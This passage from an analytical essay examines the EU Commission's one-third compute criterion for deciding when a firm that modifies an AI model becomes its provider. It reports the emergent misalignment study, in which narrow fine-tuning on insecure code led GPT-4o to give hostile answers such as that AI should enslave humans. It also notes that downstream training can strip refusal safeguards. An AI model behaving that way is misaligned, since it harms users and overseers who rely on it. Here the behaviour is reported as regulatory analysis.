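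Public compute estimates for large models, such as those from the research group Epoch AI, may help. Pistillo and Villalobos used Epoch AI's list to count about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. The Commission neither endorses nor rules out such estimates. It allows any method that the person estimating believes to be accurate within 30%, so whether a public estimate is acceptable should depend on its quality. An estimate based on published parameter and token counts is easy to check and should suffice. An estimate for a closed model whose developer has disclosed neither count is much weaker, and a modifier that relies on it to avoid the fallback threshold is taking a risk.

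### What a 30% error does to the ratio

The Commission accepts an estimate if the true figure is, in the provider's best judgement, within 30% of it. The error in the ratio can be larger, because one estimate may be too low and the other too high. If the modifier's true compute is 30% higher than reported and the original model's is 30% lower, the true ratio is 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or 1.86 times the reported one. If the errors are reversed, it is 0.54 times the reported one.

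If the reported ratio is anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.62, the true ratio could therefore be on either side of one-third. If the original's compute is known exactly, the range narrows to between 0.26 and 0.48. The AI Office had proposed a much tighter rule in April, accepting approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. Errors of that size in both compute figures would have left only ratios from 0.30 to 0.37 in doubt.

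The Commission doesn't say whether uncertainty in the estimates counts for or against the firm. A cautious firm would refine its estimate if the ratio came out above 0.18. The best way to do so is usually to choose a method whose errors affect both sides of the ratio equally and cancel. When the firm retrains all the weights of a dense model, most of the error in the 6 × P × D approximation cancels this way, so a ratio of token counts is far more reliable than one hardware estimate divided by another.

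### What to record

The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A modifier that concludes it is not a provider has no such duty, but it will need much the same record to defend that conclusion:

- the exact version of the original model, its compute figure, and a dated copy of the source
- whether the original has systemic risk, and so which definition applies to both sides
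- the type and number of GPUs, running time, number format and measured utilisation
- tokens processed, including repeats, and the total, active and trainable parameters
- synthetic data generated, including what the firm discarded, and whether it is public
- anything left out of the count, with the reason
- the resulting ratio with its error range, and a running total if the firm modifies the same model again

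If the firm used the fallback threshold, it should also keep its request to the original developer and any reply, because the fallback applies only when the firm cannot obtain the original model's actual training compute.

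## Where the criterion gives doubtful answers

For most firms that fine-tune a model, the ratio is so small that they are clearly not providers under the criterion. Critics doubt that this is always right, because a little training can change a model a great deal. In a few other cases, such as when several firms modify a model in turn, the Guidelines give no clear answer.

### Small changes with large effects

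The best-known evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. When the researchers rewrote the requests in the training examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, the effect almost disappeared.

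OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, but the fine-tuning must have used a tiny fraction of it. If each example had 1,000 tokens, a generous guess, the dataset came to 6 million tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.00006% of the training data, less than 1/500,000 of the one-third threshold.

A small amount of training can occasionally raise capabilities too. Pistillo and Villalobos mention UL2R, a method that changes the training objective and can greatly improve a language model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute. They treat it as an exception, since fine-tuning mostly sharpens abilities that a model already has. Modifiers can also undo safeguards. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) say in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that if a developer trains a model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, for example,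 someone downstream could override that training.

The European Commission's main reply is that the test has to be simple to check. It only requires dividing one compute figure by another, whereas a firm would have to test a model to show that its behaviour has stayed the same. Many people would have to run those tests. Pistillo and Villalobos report that at the end of 2024 the sharing platform Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. In its FAQ, the Commission says its approach lets "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive burden.

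The Commission also relies on the original provider to foresee risks. It argues that this provider cannot foresee the systemic risk from a very large modification, which implies that the provider should foresee the risk from smaller ones. In April 2025 the AI Office went further and assumed that no downstream modification at that time significantly changed systemic risk. The insecure-code experiment suggests that this reliance on foresight is optimistic, because the effect surprised even the researchers who found it. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the organisation is not a provider, nobody has to assess the risks of the resulting bot.

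The objection matters less for ordinary models. The new provider's duties for these models are mostly paperwork, which would not stop a model from giving hostile answers. The legal standard also refers to generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and a model can become much more hostile without a significant change in any of them.

The choice of a third is also open to doubt. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed 15% for American rules, based on published measurements of how a language model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. In their calculation, a 2% fall in error is about the smallest that researchers can reliably distinguish from noise, and it takes about 14.4% more compute than the original training (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). By the same formula, a third more compute cuts the error by about 4%. A modifier can therefore make a measurable improvement with less than half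 the compute that the Commission's criterion requires. But a measurable change may not be significant, and the formula describes general training, not fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

A firm can improve a model without training it by letting it use more compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds it surveys imposes duties based on this extra compute. The modification compute is zero, however capable the model becomes. This is a weaker objection to the one-third criterion than to compute thresholds in general, because the firm has not changed the model and the original provider can test it under the same conditions.

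### When the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Office's consultation draft had a separate rule for modifying a model below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original's compute and the modifier's compute together exceeded the threshold, the modifier would take on the systemic-risk duties, provided it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have examined the model for systemic risks, because the original was below the threshold. The modifier would have had to assess the whole model, not just its own changes.

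The Commission left this rule out of the Guidelines' section on modifiers and gave no reason there. It had consulted industry, civil society and academics for a month and says it took their input into account, but it does not link any response to this decision. Hacker and Holweg supported the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development between them.

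Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an outside firm modifies it with another 2 × 10²⁴:

- The ratio is 2 ÷ 9, or 0.22, so the criterion indicates that the firm is not a provider.
- The sum is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the draft rule would have made the firm the provider of a systemic-risk model.

The annex to the Guidelines closes only part of this gap. Under its rule on inherited weights, the modified model totals 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that it has systemic-risk capabilities. But the duties fall on a provider, and that rule does not make anyone a provider. The original developer marketed a model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the European Commission counts only work by or for that developer as part of that model's lifecycle. Read literally, the Guidelines give nobody a provider's duties for the modified systemic-risk model.

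The Commission could avoid that result by relying on the "significant change" standard and arguing that a model which crosses the systemic-risk threshold has changed significantly in systemic risk, whatever the ratio. The AI Office's reason for the draft rule would support this argument. The firm could answer that 22% more compute may barely affect what the model can do, and that crossing 10²⁵ FLOP triggers a legal presumption but doesn't show a jump in ability. The Commission's position seems better, because its own criterion is only indicative and otherwise no one would assess the model. A firm in this position should probably notify the Commission and argue in the notification that the model presents no systemic risk.

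Few firms will take a model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP while adding no more than a third of its original compute. Such a modification can raise the total to at most 4/3 of the original, so the original model must have used more than 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it used less, a modifier that reaches the threshold alone will have added more than a third, and the criterion will indicate that it is a provider.

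### Several modifiers in a row

The gap is wider when several firms modify a model in turn. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm in Lyon modifies it with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and publishes the weights. A firm in Turin then takes the Lyon version and adds 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Each firm has used 30% of the compute behind the model it started from. But the Commission does not say which model is the "original" for the Turin firm, or whether the Lyon firm's work counts against it:

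| How to calculate the ratio | Lyon firm | Turin firm |
|---|---|---|
| Own compute ÷ compute of the model it started from | 30% | 30% |
| Own compute ÷ compute of the first developer's model | 30% | 39% |
| All modifications so far ÷ compute of the first developer's model | 30% | 69% |

On the simplest reading, the original is the model the firm started from, since that is the model it modifies. But the Commission says in the Guidelines that a modifier may not know the original's compute because "the provider of the original model" has not communicated it. The Lyon firm is apparently not a provider, so this phrase suggests that the original is the first developer's model. It is probably weak evidence, as the Commission shows no sign of having considered a chain of modifiers when it wrote that passage.

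If the simplest reading is right, several firms can transform a model in stages without any of them becoming a provider. If three firms in turn each add 30% to the compute used so far, the total grows by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2. A model that started at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold, would end at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above it.

Pistillo and Villalobos would add all the fine-tuning together and compare the total with the 15% they propose. This would stop companies from splitting a large modification between them, but it could also make the Turin firm a provider because of work it did not do and may know little about. For an ordinary model, Recital 109 reduces the burden, since the Turin firm would have to document only its own changes. Deliberate splitting would still be hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on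 the compute figures companies report and have no independent technical means of checking whether a company has divided its training to stay below a threshold.

### Original providers and outsiders

Suppose the developer of an open-weight model and an outside firm each train the same weights further, on the same data, with 40% of the original compute. The outside firm has probably become the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the developer has not created a new model, and would not have done so even by doubling the model's compute.

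This is less unfair to the outsider than it looks, because the developer already has a provider's duties. It must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and apply its copyright policy to the new data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. Calling the updated version a new model would add little to these duties. Below one third, the outsider is better off, because a modest update can require the developer to revise its documents, while an outsider who makes the same change has no duties as a model provider.

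The developer's advantage is clearer for models marketed before 2 August 2025. The 2027 deadline can cover the developer's own later versions but probably not an outsider's. For two years, then, an outsider may have to document its changes to an older model while the developer does not yet have to document equally large changes. The argument for the lifecycle rule is that a developer needs time to assemble records for an old model, but this hardly applies to recent training.

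### Has anyone crossed one third?

In July 2025 the Commission expected that few modifications would meet the criterion. To test that expectation, it helps to convert between two ways of describing the same work. A firm may state its training as a share of the finished model's total compute, whereas the criterion compares it with the original's compute alone. The conversion is:

ratio = share ÷ (1 − share)

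A modifier that accounts for a quarter of the combined training compute has used one third of the original model's compute (0.25 ÷ 0.75), and one that accounts for half has used 100% of it.

Developers seem to have used at least a third as much compute for later training as for pre-training for some time. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that later training may have made up 40% of the compute for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, which is about 67% of the compute used for pre-training. The criterion did not apply because OpenAI was training its own model, but another developer who modified an open-weight model with the same proportion of compute would be at twice the threshold.

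The most interesting candidate is Composer 2, a coding model from the American software company Cursor. Cursor reportedly built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reportedly did most of the training itself. If both reports are right, Cursor used more compute than it took to train Kimi K2.5, which puts the ratio above 100%, more than three times the threshold.

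Even that might not settle the matter, because if much of Cursor's training was reinforcement learning, the ratio depends on whether the compute used to generate answers counts. This is unclear for models without systemic risk. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, updates to the parameters made up only 23% of the compute. With the same split, a ratio of 100% counting all the compute would fall to 23% counting only the updates, which is below one third. The Commission may have to decide this for the first firm that clearly tests its criterion.

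The Commission names no modifier that has become a provider in its Guidelines or FAQ. Its enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so this is weak evidence that no firm has become one. The July 2025 expectation is probably still right for ordinary fine-tuning, but it looks much less safe for companies that start from open weights and run a large training programme of their own.

### Other ways to draw the line

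Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. The modifier lists the ways in which the changed model could fail and the people each failure could affect. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they are likely to occur and how easily someone would detect them. If the scan reveals a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used. (They discuss the consultation draft and describe its threshold as a share of the original's compute, which was true only of the later Guidelines.)

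This would catch the organisation that trains on hate speech, but also many firms that the Commission wants to leave alone. One of Hacker and Holweg's examples is a model fine-tuned on news reports about real people, which then falsely accuses someone of a crime. They consider the fine-tuning a substantial modification because the personal data in the reports made the risk foreseeable. The Ghent firm's insurance letters presumably contain personal data too, so the firm might well become a provider at a ratio of 0.03%. Hacker and Holweg also say that reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback is generally a substantial modification, whatever its scale.

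The cost would fall heavily on small firms. Every modifier would have to run a scan, if only to establish that it had no further duties. Two competent people could also reach different conclusions about the same model. Hacker and Holweg accept that their full programme, which includes running the same tests on the original and the modified model, could be prohibitive for smaller companies. They suggest a lighter version for those firms with a scan, a code of conduct and documentation templates. Even with the lighter version, a firm far below the threshold could no longer stop after a short calculation, which is the main attraction of the Commission's test.

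The choice of test could also affect product liability. Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever becomes a new provider under the Act should also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so be liable for certain injuries and damage that a defective model causes. The Guidelines do not cover liability law, so a court would not have to follow the one-third criterion. Firms below the threshold can also be liable under national law for failing to take reasonable care, so they have some reason to examine the consequences of a small modification even when the Commission does not ask them to.

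Williams and colleagues set out three broader options for regulators: place duties on modifiers directly, require the original developers to guard against harmful modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They favour starting with guidance and duties on original developers, then adding targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. The Commission also relies on original developers for small changes, but it selects modifiers by how much work they did, not how much risk they create. Relying on original developers works best when they control access to the model. A developer that has published its weights can test how easily someone could remove the safeguards, but it cannot stop anyone from doing so. Williams and colleagues also warn that developers might respond to such duties by restricting harmless modifications.

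*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* starts from the law's need to define a model before it can determine when someone has changed one. It proposes that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, while a system also includes components such as an interface. On that definition, a firm that writes new instructions for a chatbot or connects it to a document archive has changed the system but not the model. Hacker and Holweg would still scan such changes and could treat a firm as a model provider if its archive held, say, sensitive nuclear material. The narrower definition seems preferable here because the danger comes from the archive, not the model. It would not help the Lyon and Turin firms, though, because both have changed the parameters and it is unclear how much change makes a new model.
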